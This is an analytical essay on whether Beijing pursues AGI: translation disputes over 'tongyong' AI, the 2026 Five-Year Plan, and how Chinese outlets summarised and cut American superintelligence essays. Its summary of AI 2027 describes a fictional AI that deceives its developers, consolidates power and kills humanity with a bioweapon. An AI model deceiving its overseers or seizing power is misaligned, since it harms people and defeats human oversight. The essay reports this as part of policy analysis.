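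The Believer's best reply is that China has no giant clusters because American export controls keep the chips out, and that it would build them if it could. The Skeptic answers that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centres, many of them underused. This is strong evidence against a coordinated rush but weaker evidence about what officials believe, because the scattering has another explanation. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that local governments competed to build data centres to meet official targets, often with little regard for demand.

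The Believer also cites the Bank of China, which in January 2025 promised the AI industry a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. The Skeptic replies that the money also covers robots, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that Stargate, an American data-centre project, planned to spend $100 billion a year.

Chan proposes three indicators of a race, and in February 2026 he found none of them pointing that way:

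- **Chip imports.** A government in a hurry would have let in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible. Beijing has tried to balance imports against support for Chinese chipmakers.
- **Centralised computing.** There is no sign that the state is taking over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, describes the national computing network as a long-term project.
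- **Open models.** A racing government would want its best models kept secret. Beijing encourages Chinese companies to release theirs for anyone to use.

All three indicators test whether Beijing is rushing to build AGI. A government that expected AGI in 15 years and feared losing access to American chips would also protect its own chipmakers, so the first indicator cannot show that Beijing has no interest in AGI. The other two could change. In the 2026 DigiChina forum, published a month after Chan's article, Paul Triolo noted that China's new Five-Year Plan includes exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters. In the same forum, Martin Chorzempa observed that the plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to close their models.

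Chan attributes the lack of haste to officials seeing AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. The AI+ initiative resembles "Internet+", a 2015 policy to spread the internet through the economy, and no country "won" the internet. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* and the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also emphasise adoption across the economy. Chan adds that Chinese participants in the AGI debate often assume China could catch up quickly even if the United States reached AGI first.

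He also observes that Chinese policy documents set dates for adopting AI but not for an explosive increase in its capabilities. By 2023 the Chinese term for AGI had reached the Politburo, probably because of ChatGPT, but Chinese policy had not adopted the dates in American forecasts.

### The case that AGI is central

Matthew Johnson made the fullest opposing argument in October 2025, in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. His best point is that spreading AI is compatible with building AGI. Applications bring in money and political support, and breakthroughs in general models free China from foreign suppliers. This is a good answer to the Skeptic, who treats every official remark about applications as evidence that Beijing is not pursuing AGI, even though American laboratories sell applications too.

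Johnson also shows how widely the term spread after 2023. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for *tongyong* AI and co-hosted a competition with more than 300 project teams. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a software centre for it in 2024. Shanghai's April 2025 programme divides the subject into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. That list looks more like a research agenda for general intelligence than a plan to subsidise chatbots. ChinaTalk's Skeptic focuses on applications in the local policies and does not explain Shanghai's list.

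Johnson's reading of national policy is less convincing. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to plan for both *tongyong* large models and models for specific industries. Johnson took this as a sign that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy, but *tongyong* almost certainly has the more modest meaning of "general-purpose" here, because the ministry contrasts it with industry-specific models. In discussing the AI+ plan, he writes of "AGI-adjacent capabilities" and "applied AGI". He concedes that Xi did not use the term in a 2018 speech but argues that the speech presupposed AGI ambitions anyway. He thus finds support for his conclusion whether or not a text uses the term. Chan comes close to doing the reverse, since he reads the term as "general-purpose AI" where it appears and takes its absence as a lack of interest in AGI.

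Translation also affects the most competitive line that Johnson quotes. In his version, Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The Chinese is *zhanling xianji, yingde youshi* (占领先机、赢得优势). *Xianji* means an early opening or a head start. Nothing in the phrase means "decisive", a word that recalls the "decisive advantage" of the race narrative. In the Chinese readout, reposted by the Zhejiang Provincial Department of Transport, the phrase is part of a statement that China must achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to get ahead and gain an advantage in AI. In the summary above CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi stresses the importance of "achieving superiority in AI". Xi's line is competitive in any translation, but it concerns AI as a whole.

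Specialists drew different conclusions about that competition from the same readout. In DigiChina's forum on the session, Triolo argued that Chinese leaders increasingly believed the United States was racing to AGI to gain a decisive advantage over China, and that Xi was responding. Kristy Loke thought Beijing saw a contest it could win by adopting AI faster. If Triolo is right, the American race narrative reached Chinese leaders and made them fear Washington's intentions. The readout alone cannot confirm this, because American chip controls would explain Xi's emphasis on domestic chips and software just as well.

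### Hannas and Chang on the brain-inspired route

Hannas and Chang think the argument over the term is a distraction, and they said both sides "are talking the same endgame". They told Kuo that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

Chinese use of the acronym "AGI" is not always a sign of interest in artificial general intelligence. Zilan Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai and an online guide called "Way to AGI" that has attracted more than two million visitors. Only two of the guide's hundreds of documents are about AGI as a concept. Much of the rest teaches people to build simple AI products and make money from them.

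CSET's own publications also treat the term inconsistently. A translator's note in a CSET version of a Beijing policy says that Chinese writers who use the term "are usually referring to a broadly capable form of AI", not AI that resembles human cognition. The note refers readers to a 2022 CSET paper in which Hannas, Chang and two colleagues reject "AGI" as ambiguous, along with its usual association with human-level intelligence. Another study by the same team, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, translates the Chinese as "General Purpose AI". Yet CSET's one-page *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* opens with "China's public claim to be building artificial general intelligence", so someone who read only the summary would take away the stronger claim.

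Hannas, Chang and colleagues offer better evidence about Chinese research than about terminology. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) covers Chinese doubts that such models lead to general AI at all. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou) reports that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring another route, in which an AI system with values defined by the party learns by interacting with real surroundings. Other Chinese researchers look to brain science for ideas.

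The best-known of these institutes is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the computer scientist Zhu Songchun founded in 2020 after returning from the University of California, Los Angeles. *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), a World Robot Conference brochure for the institute, reports that Zhu started special classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021, and that in 2023 the institute and Peking University created a national key laboratory with *tongyong rengong zhineng* in its name. It adds that in 2024 the institute presented "Tong Tong", an artificial little girl, as the world's first general intelligent agent, and that the Beijing government mentioned Tong Tong in its annual work report.

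If Chinese officials take this route seriously, the number of GPUs in a cluster is weak evidence of their ambitions, because a researcher who doubts that more chips will produce AGI has no reason to ask for 100,000 of them. ChinaTalk's Skeptic answers that AI has a long history of research agendas that would have produced AGI "if only they worked". But that is an objection to the science, and ChinaTalk set out to judge only what China intends.

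The more serious objection is that a government can support AGI research without racing to build it. It can pay for laboratories and special classes for decades without expecting a result soon. Hannas and Chang's team cites a mandate to achieve "first mover advantage", a phrase that refers to AI in general in the 2017 plan. Their work makes a good case that the Chinese state funds people who want to build AGI, but it does not establish that the leadership expects them to succeed within a few years.

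### One phrase in the 2026 Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 the term entered China's Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities to 2030. The phrase is *tansuo tongyong rengong zhineng fazhan lujing* (探索通用人工智能发展路径), or word for word "explore general AI development paths". It can become either of these in English:

- "Explore ways of developing general-purpose AI." This is industrial policy. The products exist, and planners want to find the best way to improve and spread them.
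- "Explore pathways to AGI." This is a research goal. The state is looking for a route to something that nobody has built.

The surrounding text leaves it unclear which version is right. The phrase follows a list of technologies to encourage, such as agents and robots, which fits the first version. The plan also uses *tongyong* to describe large models that China should develop alongside industry-specific ones. But Beijing's 2023 measures contain nearly the same words, "exploring new paths" for *tongyong* AI, in a passage that Johnson reads as being about embodied and brain-inspired systems. If the national planners had that passage in mind, the second version is closer to what they meant.

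American and other English-language readers mostly translated the term as "AGI". AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) translates the phrase as "exploring pathways towards AGI development", but warns that the Chinese wording may not have the same connotations. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, which is true only if the mention in the 2017 plan does not count. A post on the forum LessWrong is headlined *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, but translates the term as "general artificial intelligence".

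The same dispute arose in the comments on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. One reader objected that the term had been in Chinese plans since 2017 and probably meant general-purpose AI. Another replied that a Five-Year Plan, unlike the 2017 document, commits state resources and usually affects the promotion of provincial leaders. Both points are fair. The phrase matters more because it is in a Five-Year Plan, but its meaning is still unclear.

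Even when translated with "AGI", the phrase is a weak declaration of a race. Trivium and AI Safety in China both read "explore" as cautious, because the planners give no date and do not commit to one technical approach. Competitive language appears elsewhere in the plan. Chorzempa quotes "fierce international competition" and a call to win the "strategic initiative", and compares them with the American government's AI plan. Readers who translate the earlier phrase as "AGI" can easily combine it with this language and find a race to AGI, while those who see "general-purpose AI" will find an ordinary industrial rivalry.

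A stronger line for Hannas and Chang's case appears in a list of scientific projects, and neither Trivium nor AI Safety in China mentions it. In Euclera's translation, the planners intend to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a stronger verb than "explore", and "brain-inspired" is hard to reconcile with an ordinary chatbot. But the list places the line under brain science, after research on treating brain diseases, rather than under AI, where the planned work covers chips, software, model design and algorithms. The line also has no date of its own. In the 2026 DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan describes official signals on AGI as "tellingly sparse" but present, which fits both phrases.

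### What public texts cannot show

A secret AGI programme would not appear in a Five-Year Plan. Chan gives two reasons to doubt that one exists: officials and state laboratories use the Chinese term for AGI openly, and a government hiding such a programme would probably stop company founders from talking about AGI in public. These arguments show that the subject is not taboo, but they do not rule out a secret programme, since a government can allow public discussion of a technology while concealing its own work on it.

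Chan's indicators are more useful here. A secret programme on the American scale would need enormous numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the country's best engineers. Beijing would have to import the chips or take them from companies that already have plans for them, and either would be hard to hide for long. ChinaTalk describes a similar warning sign, a radical centralisation of resources together with a change of tone in public statements.

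A small programme could escape notice, especially one that used brain-inspired methods and few chips. The indicators work best for the American route to AGI, and they would probably miss the Chinese route that Hannas and Chang describe.

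## AI 2027 in Chinese media, April 2025

On April 3, 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans at every task by the end of 2027. Chinese editors and bloggers began summarising it within a day. They generally kept its dates, although Chinese policy documents set no date for AGI. Several of them, including the editors of the only article to appear on mainstream news sites, removed China from the scenario.

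### China's role in the scenario

The story centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI models to speed up research on the next one. The models are called Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, also fictional, is DeepCent.

In AI 2027, China is behind at first because American export controls limit its supply of chips. It has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, and DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. In mid-2026, under the heading "China Wakes Up", the party's general secretary gives in to hawks who warn him about the race to AGI. He nationalises Chinese AI research, gathers the best researchers around DeepCent and sends more than 80 percent of new chips to a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the learned numbers needed to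 run a copy of the model. The American president responds by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

Later that year OpenBrain's staff discover that their newest AI has been lying to them. They have to decide whether to slow down while China is only a few months behind. AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and the AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to models that people can monitor, and a small American committee ends up with a superintelligence that strikes a deal with a weaker Chinese one. The website also describes a coup against the Chinese Communist Party, a democratic revolution and a Chinese AI that betrays the party.

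China is the villain in the scenario, and fear of China is the main reason the Americans keep going after they have seen the warning signs. A summary without China therefore leaves out why nobody stops. *AI 2027* calls its scenario a prediction, "not a recommendation or exhortation". Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen on a July 2026 report that calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

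*AI 2027* has also had its dates revised. Even in April 2025, 2027 was only the most likely single year in the forecast. The medians, the dates by which a milestone had an even chance of being reached, were later. For a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the best engineers can do, but faster and more cheaply, they ranged from 2028 to 2030, according to the original text that Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum. In July 2025 the forecast moved a year and a half later, and then it moved back toward the earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the project's next update shortened the timelines slightly more. Chinese headlines with "2027" made the forecast look firmer than it was, although the year was in the original title too.

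### AI Era's version

Two users of the forum LessWrong, jeanne_ and eeeee, studied the first Chinese reactions to AI 2027 in a post titled *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*. They searched Chinese news outlets, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, used an AI research tool to find more, and concentrated on April 4 to 7. They describe one news article, one forum thread, two videos and five posts by individuals. Journals and government institutes can't publish anything in four days, so the sample mostly shows how enthusiasts and fast commercial editors responded.

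AI Era, one of the commercial outlets that translate much of the American writing on AI, published the news article on the messaging platform WeChat less than a day after the scenario's release. The article then appeared on Sina Finance, a large financial news site, and the news site The Paper. The headline was about a "doomsday timeline" in which superintelligence takes over the world in 2027 and humans become NPCs, the background characters in a video game.

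The article opens with a timeline, which jeanne_ and eeeee translated in full. The table sets it beside the original up to July 2027.

| Date | *AI 2027* | AI Era's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents appear but are unreliable | No entry |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest data centres ever and wants to beat both China and its American competitors | The world's most expensive AI is born |
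| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50 percent faster, and the company considers what China would gain by stealing its model | Programming becomes automated |
| Mid-2026 | "China Wakes Up" | No entry |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs | AI replaces some jobs |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain trains Agent-2 | No entry |
| February 2027 | "China Steals Agent-2" | No entry |
| March 2027 | Breakthroughs in algorithms lead to Agent-3 | A breakthrough in algorithms leads to Agent-2 |
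| April and May 2027 | OpenBrain tries to align Agent-3, and the US government tightens security | No entry |
| June 2027 | AI does most of OpenBrain's research | AI learns to improve itself and catches up with human researchers |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces AGI | AGI is achieved |

Some of this is ordinary shortening, since AI Era also dropped months that have little to do with China. But both headings that name China are missing, as are the references to China in the remaining entries. The March entry also introduces Agent-2 too late. In the original, Agent-2 exists by January and China steals it in February. Perhaps an editor who had cut both months needed another place to introduce it.

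The last two entries in AI Era's timeline have Agent-4 surpassing human researchers in September 2027 and Agent-5 consolidating power in December, with only months of human control left. The timeline follows only AI 2027's race ending, since in the slowdown ending OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models. It describes the catastrophe but omits the race that causes it and the alternative in which people avoid it.

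AI Era's editors kept the timeline forecast but cut the race narrative. They also kept the alarming material, reporting that Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 70 percent, and closed with sceptics who found the scenario unscientific or unrealistic.

### The 76-page mistake

AI Era's headline called *AI 2027* a 76-page document, but it has 71 pages. jeanne_ and eeeee found the same wrong number in several items, including an April 6 post on a small site called Yumiok. Two writers are unlikely to get the same wrong number independently. It is much more likely that one copied the other or both copied someone else.

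The Yumiok post has other things in common with AI Era's article. It mentions automated programming in early 2026, self-improving models in 2027 and Agent-5 consolidating power at the end of that year, and it leaves out China entirely. If its author worked from AI Era's summary, which had already left China out, nobody at Yumiok had to decide to remove it. The same may be true of Sina Finance and The Paper, so one cautious editor could be responsible for the omission in all four places.

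This casts doubt on another claim in the study, that all the items seem to draw directly on the English original. Many of them link to it, but the links could have been copied with the rest of the text. At least one of the shortened versions, though, was probably made separately from AI Era's. On Tencent News, a blogger called Liu Pangpang published a timeline that starts in mid-2025 and has an entry for China in mid-2026. AI Era's version has neither.

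Liu called the scenario scaremongering, though worth reading, and left out DeepCent and the rivalry between the two countries. He kept the line about China fully awakening in mid-2026 and jokingly asked whether "we" hadn't already woken up ahead of schedule. In the original scenario, the awakening is the general secretary's decision to nationalise an industry. Liu made it a matter of national pride, and jeanne_ and eeeee think he meant the Chinese public rather than the state. His post had one like and one comment, so it is weak evidence of whether Beijing had "awoken", then or by 2026.

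### Where Chinese readers discussed the race

Four of the nine items left out China almost entirely. The other five mentioned it, some in a sentence and some at length.

The most open discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site similar to Quora. Someone asked on April 4 what people thought of the forecast, and the question drew 155,480 views and at least 36 answers. Zhihu had locked the thread by April 7 because the site had accepted it as a trending post. The study describes audience interest as low "across the board", which is true of the blogs and videos but hard to reconcile with this thread.

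Zhihu users argued about whether AGI could come as soon as AI 2027 predicts, how hard it would be to control and whether companies should keep their models secret. A user called Arima Kana took the forecast more seriously than others because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up well. Two other users dismissed it as "semi-science fiction" and suspected that its authors wanted to influence American policy. Hu Yiming described it as part of an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" among people around OpenAI, and criticised its treatment of China and of chip controls.

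Many users complained that the scenario was biased against China. One asked why former OpenAI staff "hate China" when, by that user's figure, 28 percent of the company were Chinese immigrants. A few were hawkish in turn and wanted the government to take a harder line on the United States or to "reunite with Taiwan". A race narrative could therefore harden opinion even among people who reject it. However, these were a few angry forum users, not the people who decide policy on Taiwan.

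The complaint about bias has some basis in the text. In the scenario, China catches up largely by stealing an American model. A commenter under the study thought this would put off Chinese readers who had watched DeepSeek, a Chinese company, produce good models of its own. A critique reproduced in *se gyges response to ai 2027* includes the similar objection that Chinese AI in the story is always unaligned, meaning it doesn't pursue the goals its makers intended. But the AI that exterminates humanity in the race ending is American.

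Some individual authors also kept the sensitive material. On Juejin, a site for programmers, one posted a short, faithful summary titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". It covered the theft, Taiwan, both endings and how competition pushes both countries to neglect safety. jeanne_ and eeeee believe that the label "science fiction" protected the post from censorship. It may have, but Zhihu users applied almost the same label just to call the forecast silly. The post also had only 24 views by April 18, so censors may never have seen it.

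Liu Wei, who blogs at "Let's make AGI Real", wrote about the theft and the Chinese AI's betrayal in detail, using the nickname "East Big" (东大) for China. He also raised limits on energy and data that he thought AI 2027 had overlooked. But his blog runs on WordPress, which is difficult to use in China, and he may live elsewhere. If so, his frankness doesn't show what a writer in China could publish.

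A much shorter post on the microblogging site Weibo, from an account affiliated with Peking University, kept the central argument. It mentioned the race between the United States and China and explained that geopolitical pressure makes slowing down difficult. AI Era could have done the same in a sentence, so lack of space does not explain why it left the argument out.

A user of the video site Bilibili posted the first 46 minutes of Dwarkesh Patel's three-hour podcast interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander, with Chinese subtitles. The clip stops before the section called "Race with China", and the uploader never posted the rest, so jeanne_ and eeeee suspect a political choice. But the clip also leaves out a section on whether superintelligence can transform science, which seems unlikely to be censored. The uploader may have stopped because subtitling three hours of conversation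 is a lot of work for a video with 844 views.

### Censorship as a signal

When the study appeared, people in China could open the *AI 2027* website without a VPN. jeanne_ and eeeee propose watching whether this changes. They argue that if China's leaders came to see AGI as a matter of national security, the authorities might block foreign AGI forecasts more consistently, especially those about competition with China. The authorities might also tighten control of the domestic discussion until everyone repeated similar views, and start issuing official messages about China's AI capabilities and ambitions. If texts like *AI 2027* continued to circulate fairly freely, AGI might not yet be a priority for the leadership.

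The website could have stayed open for other reasons, even if the Politburo was deeply worried about superintelligence. According to the study itself, Chinese censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people, which a long English text with a small Chinese readership could not do. Commenters added that the firewall works from a list of banned sites, and that even popular new sites can take months to be added. One noted that China blocks the newsletter platform Substack but not Substack newsletters with their own web addresses. Another thought that the censors might be clever enough to distinguish predicting a coup from advocating one.

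The cuts in Chinese articles are just as hard to interpret. The study lists four possible causes: a cautious writer, an editor's advice, a publisher's rules or an order from the authorities. It could not determine which applied to AI Era, and warns against reading too much into a single case. A Chinese editor would be nervous about a scenario in which China's leader approves the theft of an American model, whatever the leadership thought about AGI.

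One commenter ignored the warning and suggested that the omission of passages showing China as short of chips and dependent on theft might mean the Chinese authorities knew their country was weak. The commenter then discussed countermeasures China might take, including an invasion of Taiwan. The only evidence was editing by tech journalists and bloggers, so this foreign reader had mistaken Chinese editors' caution for a threat from the Chinese state.

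A better test would use articles that leave out Chinese politics, such as AI Era's version, which gives dates for AGI but doesn't mention China. If censors started deleting articles like that, AGI itself would have become a sensitive subject. Even then, the leaders might only be afraid of public panic about jobs. If no articles disappeared, the leaders might still be discussing AGI in the party's internal channels, as another commenter pointed out.

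Developments since April 2025 do not suggest that censors have singled out AGI. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, a later AI Frontiers study, covers more than 60 mainland sources on *AI 2027* and three other essays. It describes urgent and credible summaries that often avoid the subject of competition between the United States and China. This pattern is much the same as in the first four days and does not look like consistent blocking of foreign forecasts.

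There is some evidence of tighter control over pessimism about AI. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports that crashes involving self-driving technology attracted wide attention online and that censors then removed posts about them. State media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. The newspaper suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists because the government is promoting AI as a source of economic growth. Car crashes and lost jobs can anger many people at once, so a fear of mass mobilisation would explain the censorship at least as well as a new concern about AGI would.

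Official statements of China's AI ambitions cannot show that Beijing has recently begun to worry about AGI, because the State Council had already announced in 2017 its ambition to lead the world in AI. A recent example is the AI+ initiative of August 2025, which aims for AI to reach more than 70 percent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. An official statement that gave a date for AGI, or described what would happen to the country that reached it second, would be much better evidence.

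## Four American essays compared: what Chinese outlets kept and cut

AI Era's article on *AI 2027* kept the forecast dates but left out China. Other Chinese outlets cut other American essays about superintelligence in much the same way, though some made smaller and more precise cuts. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, compared the Chinese coverage of four such essays during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources, including WeChat articles, news sites and forum threads, and AI Frontiers published his study in May 2026.

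*AI 2027* was one of the four essays. Another was the 165-page *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He predicted superintelligence within a few years and wanted the American government to take over the leading AI companies in a new Manhattan Project to keep the United States ahead of China.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that AI researchers now anticipate superintelligence, but their abstract and executive summary give no year for it. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that bids for dominance through AI, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They also recommend building domestic chip factories because of the risks around Taiwan.

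Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one or two years away, or much further off. He called the Chinese Communist Party a threat with a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare" and argued for keeping advanced chips out of China.

### How often Chinese authors mentioned the rivalry

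Duff considers US-China competition a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 percent of his sources mention it, nearly always in passing.

| Essay | Published | Chinese sources | Share that mention US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | 13 | Roughly half, together with the next essay (estimate) |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | March 2025 | 6 | See above |
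| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | More than 20 | 60% |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | January 2026 | More than 20 | 18% |
| All four | | 61 | 43% |

The estimate in the table follows from his other numbers. If each source was about only one essay, 42 of the 61 were about *AI 2027* or *The Adolescence of Technology*, or about 21 each. About 26 sources mentioned the competition, including about 13 on *AI 2027* and four on *The Adolescence of Technology*. The remaining nine or ten were among the 19 sources on the other two essays. The share for *Situational Awareness* alone could be from about a quarter to about three quarters, depending on how many of the six articles on *Superintelligence Strategy* mentioned the competition.

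Our figure for *AI 2027* is close to the one in *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, where five of nine items dealt with US-China rivalry. Both samples include AI Era's article, so the agreement is only a partial check on our figure.

The way Amodei organised his essay probably helps explain his much lower figure. *AI 2027* is a story about a race, whereas Amodei covers five kinds of risk, including AI systems that turn against people, biological weapons and mass unemployment. He discusses the Chinese government mainly under one of them, the use of AI to seize power. A journalist with only a few paragraphs could cover jobs and bioweapons without mentioning China.

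*Superintelligence Strategy* gave editors even less to cut, because its abstract and executive summary mention "states" and "rivals" but not "China". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) introduced the argument in equally general terms, with a "superpower" facing a "rival". A Chinese summary could therefore omit US-China competition and still be faithful to these passages.

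Duff also doesn't compare Chinese coverage with coverage in other countries. A commenter under the earlier study suggested that someone examine Western coverage of *AI 2027* in the same way, and the suggestion applies to all four essays. American journalists soften such arguments too. Fortune (2025) presented *Superintelligence Strategy* as an argument for transparency and international cooperation instead of a high-stakes race. The paper does warn against a race, but it also aims to keep "the broader Western world" at the forefront.

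### What attracted readers

Duff classed 85 percent of the 61 sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay. He also describes the coverage as sympathetic, but neutral coverage is not necessarily sympathetic, since a journalist can summarise a forecast without believing it. Some of the coverage was warm. AI Era summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared, compared the coming power of AI to a sword of Damocles, and called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he is one of the best-known supporters of American chip controls against China.

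Duff collected and analysed the sources himself. He trained for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese, according to his biography in the AI Frontiers newsletter, so he did not depend on translations. But he doesn't explain in his article how he searched for sources or whether anyone else checked his classification. Coding whether a source "mentions" competition also gives a single sentence the same weight as a long discussion.

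Coverage grew over time, which Duff takes as a sign that advanced AI is becoming a more prominent subject in China, perhaps partly because of the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Four essays are too few to establish that. *Superintelligence Strategy* and *AI 2027* came out a month apart, both after DeepSeek's success, yet *AI 2027* received more than three times as much coverage. Its dramatic plot probably helped it more than its publication date did, just as a famous author helped *The Adolescence of Technology*.

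Aschenbrenner went on to run a hedge fund, and its returns set off a second wave of Chinese articles about *Situational Awareness* roughly a year after he published it. These articles are good evidence only of interest in his investments. In the United States, Fortune (2025) attributed his rise to investors' enthusiasm for AI, Silicon Valley's excitement about AGI and the idea of an arms race with China.

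Chinese readers could be impressed by those returns without accepting Aschenbrenner's dates for superintelligence, because an investor can make money from data centres and power stations even if AGI never arrives. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) found substantial support by May 2026 for his forecasts about technology and infrastructure, but policy had either not moved towards most of his political proposals or had moved away from them. A fund's performance is also unreliable evidence for a forecast. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that Aschenbrenner's fund "nearly blew up" in July.

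Duff puts total readership at probably more than a million for *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology*, and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. Most of his sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The number of readers is uncertain because someone who opens the same AI Era article on WeChat and again on Sina Finance counts twice, as does someone who returns to a forum thread for new answers. Zhihu threads make up a good part of the total, with nearly 200,000 views for *AI 2027* and nearly 280,000 for Amodei's essay.

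### From a changed word to a missing paragraph

Chinese editors softened Amodei's essay by changing words or making passages more general, the lightest kinds of edit that Duff describes. Amodei wrote about the threat of the Chinese government using AI to seize power, but a summary by the outlet 硅星GenAI mentions "misuse for seizing power" without naming a government. A headhunting firm translated "CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, as "large state entities", which could also include Washington. AI Era made a heavier edit when it removed every reference to China from its timeline for *AI 2027*.

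Duff puts a near-complete translation of Amodei's essay by Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a large financial news provider, at the heaviest end of the range. He reports that it omitted only the paragraph that singles out the party as a threat. This cut was much smaller than AI Era's, but Wall Street News called its version a full translation, so readers would not expect gaps as they would in a summary.

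The cut also misrepresented Amodei's view. He ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize power "in order of severity". In an English copy of Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), on the website of the brokerage Longbridge, the entry for the Chinese Communist Party is missing and the list begins with democratic countries. The copy still presents the list as a ranking, so a reader would conclude that the head of an American AI company considers democracies the greatest danger, ahead of dictatorships with large data centres.

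The copy has other gaps that Duff does not mention. Amodei lists ways AI could support authoritarian rule, and the last item refers to "the three aforementioned strategies", but only two come before it. The missing one is surveillance, since a later passage refers to mass surveillance as part of the same list. The section on chips refers to attempts to justify "this sale", but the preceding passage mentions no sale. These gaps may have appeared after Wall Street News published the Chinese article. The English copy seems to be a translation back from Chinese, since it calls Amodei's earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* both "Merciful Machines" and "The Compassionate Machine".

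What the editors left in is more surprising. Wallstreetcn's version includes:

- the claim that China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced chips, and that there is no reason to help its AI industry catch up;
- the proposal to arm democracies with AI, with Taiwan and Ukraine as priorities for defence;
- the proposal that democracies use their intelligence agencies to weaken authoritarian regimes from within;
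- the suggestion that people may no longer be able to accept dictatorship as a form of government once powerful AI exists.

The editors removed the party's name from the list of threats but kept most of the argument against governments like the party's. They also kept the American case for chip controls. Duff's figures probably include this article among those that mention US-China competition, so we can learn little from that category about what an editor has cut.

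Wall Street News also made the forecast sound firmer. Its introduction describes powerful AI as "highly likely" within one or two years, around 2027. In the translation that follows, Amodei claims only "a significant chance" of this and says it could take much longer. The headline also warns of a severe test for human civilisation and an AI that could arrive within one or two years. By contrast, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay to Fortune's readers more for its remedies than its warnings. The Chinese introduction covers the remedies, including controls on chip exports, but doesn't identify the country they target.

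### Caution or taste

Duff thinks self-censorship by individual authors and editors most likely explains why the outlets left China out, since the original essays are freely accessible in China and some Chinese sources discuss the rivalry openly. He adds that Chinese readers may care more about new technology than about geopolitics, which could also explain why so few outlets covered *Superintelligence Strategy*.

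Taste is a good explanation for many of the short summaries. An editor who thinks readers want to know about their jobs will fill the space with jobs. But caution is a much better explanation when an editor translates nearly 20,000 words and drops one paragraph, or replaces "CCP" with "large state entities". Dropping one paragraph from a text that long does little to save space or spare readers from boredom, and the replacement doesn't save any space.

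Duff offers another example that counts against taste as the explanation for the cuts. In April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel with the Chinese academics Xue Lan and Yi Zeng on the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Several Chinese sites carried a commentary on the event that stressed Sanders's proposal for an international treaty modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements. A treaty between rivals is also geopolitics, but it presents China as a partner. One popular commentary is weak evidence, but it suggests that editors avoid stories in which China is the enemy more than they avoid international politics.

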